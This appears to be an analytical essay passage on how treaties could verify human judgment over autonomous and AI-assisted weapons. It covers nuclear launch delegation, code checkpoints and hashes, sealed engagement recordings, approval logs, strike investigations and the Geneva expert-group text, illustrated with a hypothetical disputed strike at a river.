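The Lima statement mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a president who has ten minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles depends heavily on whatever produced the warning. If software produced it, the decision may in effect be made before the president picks up the telephone. The American nuclear policy review of 2022 tried to deal with this by promising a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. The first version of the Political Declaration, in February 2023, contained a similar promise, but the November version left it out. The Seoul blueprint restored it, but China did not endorse the blueprint.

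In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control, although several nuclear-armed states opposed it.

US presidents have also delegated authority to use nuclear weapons. In the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower authorised certain senior commanders to use them if an attack left no time to reach him or had cut communications. His successors kept versions of this arrangement, which remained secret for decades. It was meant to ensure that an enemy could not prevent a response by cutting communications, the same reason armies now give for letting munitions continue after losing contact.

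Each new British prime minister writes a letter to the commanders of the country's nuclear-armed submarines, to be opened if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters are secret, but one option is reportedly to let the commander decide. That would be an extreme form of mission command, because the prime minister who delegated the decision may be dead.

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for the same situation. According to former Soviet officers, leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. These officers would have had almost no information except what the system gave them. Wording like the Lima statement's would still have permitted the arrangement, because a human had to give the final command.

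## Checking compliance when the decisions are spread out

Governments have usually checked each other's promises about weapons by counting objects. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for strategic missiles. START I, signed in 1991, brought hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes on earlier ones. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside and differed in its warheads. Experts built a detector that let inspectors tell the two apart by their neutrons, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

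Human approval emits no detectable signal. A drone that waits for an operator and a drone that attacks by itself may have the same airframe, camera and processor. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that converting one into the other "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch". An order can have the same effect without anyone touching the drone, and most such orders are secret.

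Suppose a captain has forty munitions guarding a river crossing. An inspector there would have to find out three separate things: what the munitions can do, what the rules allow, and what people did that morning. The munitions may obey an abort signal perfectly, but the rules may let them run for a month. Or the rules may require someone to check the road every half hour, but the corporal responsible may be asleep.

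### What the system can do

Physical limits are the easiest to inspect. States declare each type of weapon with photographs and dimensions, and inspectors visit bases to measure the weapons. If a munition's battery lasts only 30 minutes, one launched after a look at the road at 05:00 cannot still be flying to strike at 11:55, whatever the captain enters. But at 100 km/h it could still travel 50 km, and the army could launch a new one every half hour without anyone looking at the road.

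The simplest physical rule would ban all armed drones, which inspectors could check by looking for bomb bays, gun mounts and attachment points under the wings. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, considers this the best option for verification but thinks it is too late for such a ban. Around 40 countries already have armed drones and will not give them up soon.

States could also disclose their legal reviews of new weapons, including the tests behind them. Boulanin, in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, argued in 2015 that the high cost of these reviews gives states a strong incentive to share information about them. A shared review would show outsiders which uses the testers had in mind and which errors they found, but not which box a captain later drew on a map. Disclosing only the method of review would reveal even less, because other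 governments could learn how the lawyers work but not what they concluded about any weapon.

Inspecting software looks harder, because no army wants foreigners reading its code. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, proposed a way to inspect only a small part of it:

1. States agree which functions only a person may command, such as firing.
2. Engineers separate the parts that control firing from the rest of the system. Inspectors may examine these parts, and they assume that everything they may not examine contains AI.
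3. Every command to fire passes through a short, readable piece of code, which Mittelsteadt calls a checkpoint.
4. Inspectors read the checkpoint and trace where a command to fire can come from.
5. They take a hash of the code, a short string of characters computed from it. Changing one character of the code changes the whole hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the code. At the next visit they compute it again and compare.

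If the design works, it shows that a command to fire can come only from an operator's console. Few existing weapons have such clearly separated parts, so the method would mostly suit future ones. The hash also shows that someone has changed the code, but not whether the change matters. Ukrainian workshops alter drone software so often that the hashes would differ at almost every inspection.

A larger problem is that a weapon can pass this inspection while software in effect makes the decision. Mittelsteadt allows for a checkpoint that accepts target coordinates from an AI program but accepts the command to fire only from a person. A soldier who approves every set of coordinates without looking would satisfy that requirement.

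Mittelsteadt also suggested looking for AI chips as a crude first check, but this has become less reliable. Ordinary processors can run AI in small drones, as Mittelsteadt acknowledged, and a piloted drone may now carry an AI chip just to steer itself through the last few hundred metres.

Inspectors could instead test the weapon without reading any code. They could pick a munition at random from a depot, launch it, and then cut its radio link, send an abort signal, or see how it responds to a dummy tank just outside its permitted area. This is a good way to check a design requirement, and a hash of the software could confirm that munitions in the field run the version that passed. But a test covers only the situations the testers thought of. Research on the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet fill that gap, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military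 AI Risks*, because it does not provide conclusive evidence that all experts would accept.

Most recent verification research concerns the computing behind large AI models rather than weapons in the field. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford study, examines "verifiable confidential computing", which aims to let a computer's owner prove facts about what it ran without exposing the program or data. That could suit a targeting program on a headquarters server better than a drone in the field. An army might prove that the version its lawyers reviewed was the one that ranked the day's targets, but this would not show whether anyone then thought about the ranking.

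### What the rules allow

Examining a munition does not reveal which officer may release it. The usual remedy is national reporting, in which each government regularly describes its laws, doctrine, training and approval procedures. These reports can show who holds formal authority in general, and a state that leaves a section blank attracts questions. But the reports will probably omit the secret thresholds and exceptions that determine who decides in practice.

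Confidence-building measures go a little further. Under the Vienna Document, members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe exchange data on their armies' main weapons and let foreign observers watch exercises. Altmann would extend both practices to remotely controlled weapons. An observer at an exercise could see whether the captain telephones the brigade before releasing the munitions. But the captain knows the observer is there and may behave differently in a war.

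A government could also make its orders verifiable without publishing them. Each time it changed the rules of engagement (ROE) or the permitted machine settings, it would deposit a hash of the new document with an outside body. After a disputed strike, it could show investigators the relevant page, and they could confirm that nobody had written a stricter rule afterwards. The document would need to include some random text. Otherwise, if it consisted only of a casualty threshold between zero and 20, an enemy who obtained the hash could hash all 21 possibilities and see which matched.

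Checking sealed orders would still miss spoken orders and units' habits. Officers in Gaza described units that followed quite different practices under the same written rules.

### Sealed engagement records

Gubrud and Altmann concluded in 2013 that inspectors could never prove in advance that a drone had no autonomous mode. They proposed checking afterwards whether a person had controlled a particular attack, roughly as follows:

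1. The operator and the commander each have a personal coded key, and the weapon will not work without both.
2. The console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands given, from just before the selection of the target until the order to attack.
3. A "glass box", a device whose design is open to everyone, stores a hash of this recording with the exact time. The recording itself stays with the army.
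4. The console sends the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately logs when the weapon fired.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes and times on regular visits.
6. If they later suspect an unlawful attack, they ask for the recording, compute its hash and compare.

A match proves that nobody has edited the recording since the attack. The two times show that the order came before the shot, and the hash on the weapon shows that the console and the weapon were in contact. Anyone who stole the inspectors' database would find only meaningless characters.

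Altmann later specified that the organisation would ask for recordings once they no longer mattered to the fighting, after some months but usually within about a year. It could choose attacks to check at random or in response to signs of trouble, such as a reaction too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could handle. A munition that destroys itself would send its data to the console before impact. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks.

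Investigators can detect violations by checking a fairly small random sample of attacks. Suppose an army makes 1,000 recorded attacks and 20 of them break the rule. Opening 50 recordings at random gives a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 20, and opening 150 gives a 96% chance. This assumes that the violation is visible in the recording and that a recording exists. To notice a missing recording, investigators would have to compare the list of recorded attacks with strikes known from other sources.

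The scheme has three limitations under delegation. First, it suits a treaty in which a person chooses every target, as Gubrud and Altmann wanted, whereas the Geneva text allows weapons to choose targets within limits. For the river munitions, the useful recording would cover the captain's settings and the last look at the road, perhaps hours before the strike. Second, a munition cannot send its data home once jamming has cut the link, so there would be least evidence where armies most want autonomy. Third, a hash protects a recording from later changes but does not guarantee that the recording was complete and genuine when it was made. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult, and Altmann calls for systematic study of possible cheating.

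### Approval logs

When a person approves a program's recommendations, the program's log may be the best evidence. An auditor could extract when each recommendation was opened and decided, what else the officer looked at, and how often each officer said no. Suppose one officer approved all 400 recommendations in a week, with a median time of nine seconds, while a colleague with similar cases rejected 30. The auditor would have good reason to ask whether the first officer had exercised any judgment.

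The log cannot show whether the operator exercised judgment, because approving nearly everything was sensible if the software was right nearly every time. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) gives the example of a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on and has no other information, and that person's log would also show no faults.

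Airport screening machines sometimes show staff a false image of a weapon inside a real bag to test whether they are paying attention. An army could run a similar test in exercises by adding recommendations it knows to be wrong, such as a farm labelled as a barracks, and counting how many officers reject them. This count would measure judgment much more directly than timing officers' decisions does, though only under exercise conditions. Doing the same in a live system would be reckless unless nothing could fire as a result.

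### Investigations and outside evidence

Investigators can connect records from different levels of command, as they did after an attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. On October 3, 2015, an American gunship fired on the hospital, which was run by Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed 42 people. The crew thought they were firing at a different building, which insurgents had seized. According to General John Campbell, then the American commander in Afghanistan, the crew had sent the target's coordinates to their headquarters about a minute before they opened fire. The headquarters had a no-strike list that included the hospital, but nobody noticed the match, and a recording of the crew alone would not have shown that mistake.

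The American military investigated itself, disciplined 16 people and released a redacted report. Médecins Sans Frontières wanted an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a body set up under Additional Protocol I. The commission needed the consent of the United States and Afghanistan but did not get it.

Investigators can use satellite images, phone videos and wreckage without a government's consent. They can work out the time of a strike from shadows, match a crater to a satellite photograph, and identify a weapon from the number on a fragment. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, investigators used photographs, videos and intercepted phone calls to trace the launcher to a particular Russian brigade. A Dutch court convicted three men in 2022 for their part in the shootdown, but the investigators ended their work in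 2023 without establishing which crew fired the missile or why.

### What the Geneva text provides

The December 2025 draft by the expert group, the GGE on LAWS, said that states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" for investigating, reporting and acting on incidents that may involve violations of the law of war. "Internal" means that each army examines itself. The draft contained no duty to share the findings or to keep records. On weapon reviews, it encouraged a voluntary exchange of "relevant practices", subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

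By July 2026 the text had moved closer to a record-keeping duty. The ICRC noted in August that paragraph 39(c) required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. People can reconstruct a traceable system's actions afterwards. Human Rights Watch reported that the version adopted in September dropped all four requirements. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record on the last day that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. An army that wants to investigate a strike will therefore depend on whatever data it chose to keep.

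Older rules under the same convention are stricter. The 1996 protocol on mines requires armed forces to record where they lay mines. A 2003 protocol requires them, as far as practicable, to record and keep information on the explosive ordnance they use. Governments accepted these duties partly because somebody has to clear the ground after a war, and a munition that has already exploded doesn't need clearing. Still, the drafters who meet in 2027 could borrow the wording and require armies to record who released an autonomous weapon, with what settings, and when a person last looked at the target area.

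### A disputed strike at the river

Suppose the brigade's government has accepted a rule like the clock clause, under which an attack must stop unless a person has looked at the area within the previous 30 minutes. Refugees reach the river road at 09:10. At 09:40 a munition hits a tractor pulling a trailer and kills eight of them. The enemy announces that nobody was controlling the weapon, and the government replies that a responsible officer was in command throughout.

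| Level | Records | Who holds them | What they could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Software versions, test results | The company and the defence ministry | Whether anyone knew that the software mistook tractors for armoured vehicles |
| Defence ministry | Legal review and approval | The ministry | Whether anyone had approved the munitions for use near public roads |
| Theatre headquarters | ROE and orders on release | The headquarters, in secret | Whether the captain was entitled to release them |
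| Brigade | The order, reconnaissance video, radio messages | The brigade's staff | What the commander wanted, and who knew about the refugees |
| Company | Settings, screen recording, renewals, abort signals | The captain's unit, with hashes held outside | When somebody last looked, and at what |
| Munition | Target image, confidence score, position | Nobody, unless it sent them before impact | Why it chose the tractor |
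| The road | Fragments, phone videos, satellite images, witnesses | Survivors, journalists, satellite companies | What hit whom, where and when |

If the government refuses to cooperate, an outside body has only the evidence from the road. A satellite photograph taken at 09:25 shows people on foot, a phone video shows the explosion at 09:40, and a fragment is enough to identify the munition. The body could conclude that this type of weapon killed civilians at least 15 minutes after they were visible from above, but it could not tell whether the munition selected the tractor itself or a person steered it there.

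Suppose the government hands over the company's recording and the hash matches. The last look at the road was at 09:00, so the attack should have stopped at 09:30, and the strike came ten minutes too late. The body can establish this breach without knowing the captain's state of mind.

The case is harder if the log shows that the captain renewed the attack at 09:20, because the brigade then complied on paper. If the screen recording shows refugees, the captain has probably committed a serious crime. If it shows an empty road because the video had frozen at 09:02 without a warning, he renewed the attack based on an old picture, and the investigators should ask who designed a console that accepts a renewal without a live image.

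The brigade's records could change the conclusion again. Suppose a reconnaissance drone filmed the refugees at 09:12, and a staff officer saw them but did not tell the captain. An inquiry that relied on the company's recording, however well sealed, would then focus on the wrong person. Gubrud and Altmann's glass boxes are on the console and the weapon, at the bottom of the chain of command. When the effective decision can be made several levels higher, the brigade's messages and video also need seals, as do the manufacturer's test reports, which may show that the danger to the tractor existed before the war began.

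The outside body could read every document in the table and still be unable to tell whether the government had broken a general duty of "appropriate human judgment".

### How checkable is each kind of commitment?

The scores below are rough judgments. Zero means there is nothing to check, and five means the commitment is about as easy to check as a limit on missile launchers.

| Commitment | If the state opens its records | If it refuses | Main reason |
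|---|---|---|---|
| General duty | 1 | 0 | Hardly any conduct clearly counts as a breach |
| Design requirement | 4 | 1 | Inspectors can test an abort signal, but wreckage rarely shows whether it worked |
| Named role or rank | 3 | 0 | Keys and signatures show who approved, which may not be who decided |
| Required procedure | 3 | 1 | Records show that a step took place, but not how carefully |
| Operating limits | 4 | 2 | The place and the target leave traces that outsiders can find |
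| Ban on a class of weapon | 3 | 2 | Depends on whether the class has distinctive hardware |

Operating limits are the easiest commitments to check. A strike outside the permitted area leaves a crater as evidence, and anyone who can photograph the wreckage can partly check compliance with a rule that allows attacks only on military vehicles. Limits on duration are harder to check from outside, because only the army knows when it released the weapon.

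The score for bans averages very different cases. A ban on all armed drones would deserve close to five, while a ban on autonomous weapons that target people might deserve two, because a drone with the forbidden software looks exactly like one steered by a pilot. The Geneva text classifies weapons by capability, so inspectors would not have to guess a designer's intentions, but they would have to know what the software can do.

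A requirement that an officer of a particular rank approve a decision is hard to verify, although it sounds precise. Outsiders cannot see a colonel's signature, and a state can add one later unless someone sealed the record at the time.

### Treaties that trust each army to police itself

Commitments on human judgment would mostly rely on an army's own orders and its country's own courts, as several existing treaties do. Gubrud and Altmann point out that the bans on expanding bullets, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, and on blinding lasers have no compliance measures, yet states regularly respect them. This is encouraging, but armies gave up little by accepting these bans, because ordinary bullets and bombs do the same job. Giving up autonomy that lets weapons work despite jamming would be a much greater sacrifice. In a study for CNAS (2022), Scharre and Lamberth cite the legal scholar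 Sean Watts, who found that effective weapons offering "unprecedented access" to enemy targets have historically been hard to regulate.

The 1997 landmine treaty goes further, requiring its members to punish violations under national law, report each year on the mines they hold and destroy, and answer questions from other members. Its record on stockpiles is good, with more than 55 million mines destroyed. But members have never used their power to send a fact-finding mission, and a group of campaign organisations that publishes an annual report does much of the monitoring. Gubrud and Altmann call this group the treaty's de facto verification mechanism. In 2022, independent researchers who examined the ground around the city of Izium found evidence that Ukraine, a member, had scattered banned mines there. Several of Russia's neighbours have since openly withdrawn from the treaty, which suggests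 that governments take the rule seriously enough not to break it while they remain members.

Unlike a mine, however, a neglected decision is not a physical object. The 1996 protocol on mines is a closer parallel because it also regulates conduct, and it requires armies to issue suitable instructions and operating procedures. But issuing instructions does not ensure that soldiers follow them. An Australian inquiry reported in 2020 that it had found credible information about 39 unlawful killings by special forces in Afghanistan, whose orders had plainly forbidden them. Some soldiers had staged evidence to make the killings look lawful in their reports, and their superiors had accepted the reports. The national justice system did eventually act, and police brought the first murder charge in 2023. That happened years after the killings and largely because witnesses talked, but a program's mistaken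 recommendation may have no witnesses.

International inspectors can also miss violations. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) notes that an early inspection system for nuclear facilities concentrated on sites governments had declared, and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. All the weapons programmes involved came to light, or ended, before they produced a bomb. A nuclear programme takes years and needs large buildings, which gives other governments time to find it, whereas a brigade workshop can change a drone's software in an afternoon.

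### Can anyone verify judgment?

Sceptics can point out that judgment happens inside a person's head. A recording may show that an officer looked at a screen for 40 seconds, but not whether the officer was thinking about the decision. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Altmann quotes, described arms control for AI-enabled weapons as "currently technically unverifiable", though it also recommended research to change that.

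Secrecy is a second difficulty. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that the openness needed to prove compliance can also reveal weaknesses to an enemy. An article in War on the Rocks, mainly about agreements to limit or monitor AI capabilities, argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. The same could happen with engagement recordings. A full recording of the river attack would answer more questions than an edited one, but it would also show the enemy how well the brigade's cameras work. Blurring the picture would leave doubts. Better AI would help investigators find violations in the video, but it would also help the enemy extract secrets from it.

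Gubrud and Altmann reply that not every treaty violation has to be detected. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they argue that evidence collected after an attack, combined with inspections and ordinary intelligence, should deter states because the risk of exposure would outweigh uncertain military benefits. Mittelsteadt similarly writes that a method can reduce harm just by making potential violators unsure they would escape detection. Lamberth and Scharre also think verification is possible for some military uses of AI, though difficult for anything based on software.

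Mittelsteadt quotes a stricter standard from Paul Nitze, a former American deputy defense secretary, who wanted to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. Recordings opened a year later would fail this test if an enemy had secretly prepared thousands of autonomous drones for one decisive attack. They would work better if human judgment eroded slowly over hundreds of strikes, because an inquiry into the early strikes could still influence the later ones.

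It is unclear whether recording people changes their behaviour, and trials of police body cameras have had mixed results. In a small trial in Rialto, California, in 2012 and 2013, officers used force about half as often on shifts when they wore cameras. In 2017, a larger randomised trial in Washington, D.C., with more than 2,000 officers, found no detectable effect. One possible reason is that a recording worries people only if they expect someone to watch it. A treaty organisation might therefore improve compliance more by reviewing 50 randomly chosen recordings a year than by storing a million and waiting for a complaint.

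The sceptics are right that nobody can verify judgment itself, but an investigator can verify some of the conditions for it, such as whether the officer had current information, enough time and a working way to stop the attack. If any of these was missing, the officer could not have exercised much judgment about that target, whatever the log records. Such evidence can therefore disprove a government's claim of human judgment more easily than prove it.

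The largest obstacle is probably political. Altmann notes that governments have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext when they opposed a treaty for other reasons. The US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999 after a debate in which verification was a major issue. Two National Academies studies later examined the technical questions, and the United States still has not ratified the treaty.

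States could try sealed records before they agree on any treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the recordings' hashes and confirm, when asked, that a recording is authentic. A government that expects false accusations would have a selfish reason to take part, since a recording sealed within seconds of a strike is far more convincing than one that appears a week later. The same seal would authenticate a recording that proves the government wrong, but nothing in a voluntary arrangement would force the government to release it.
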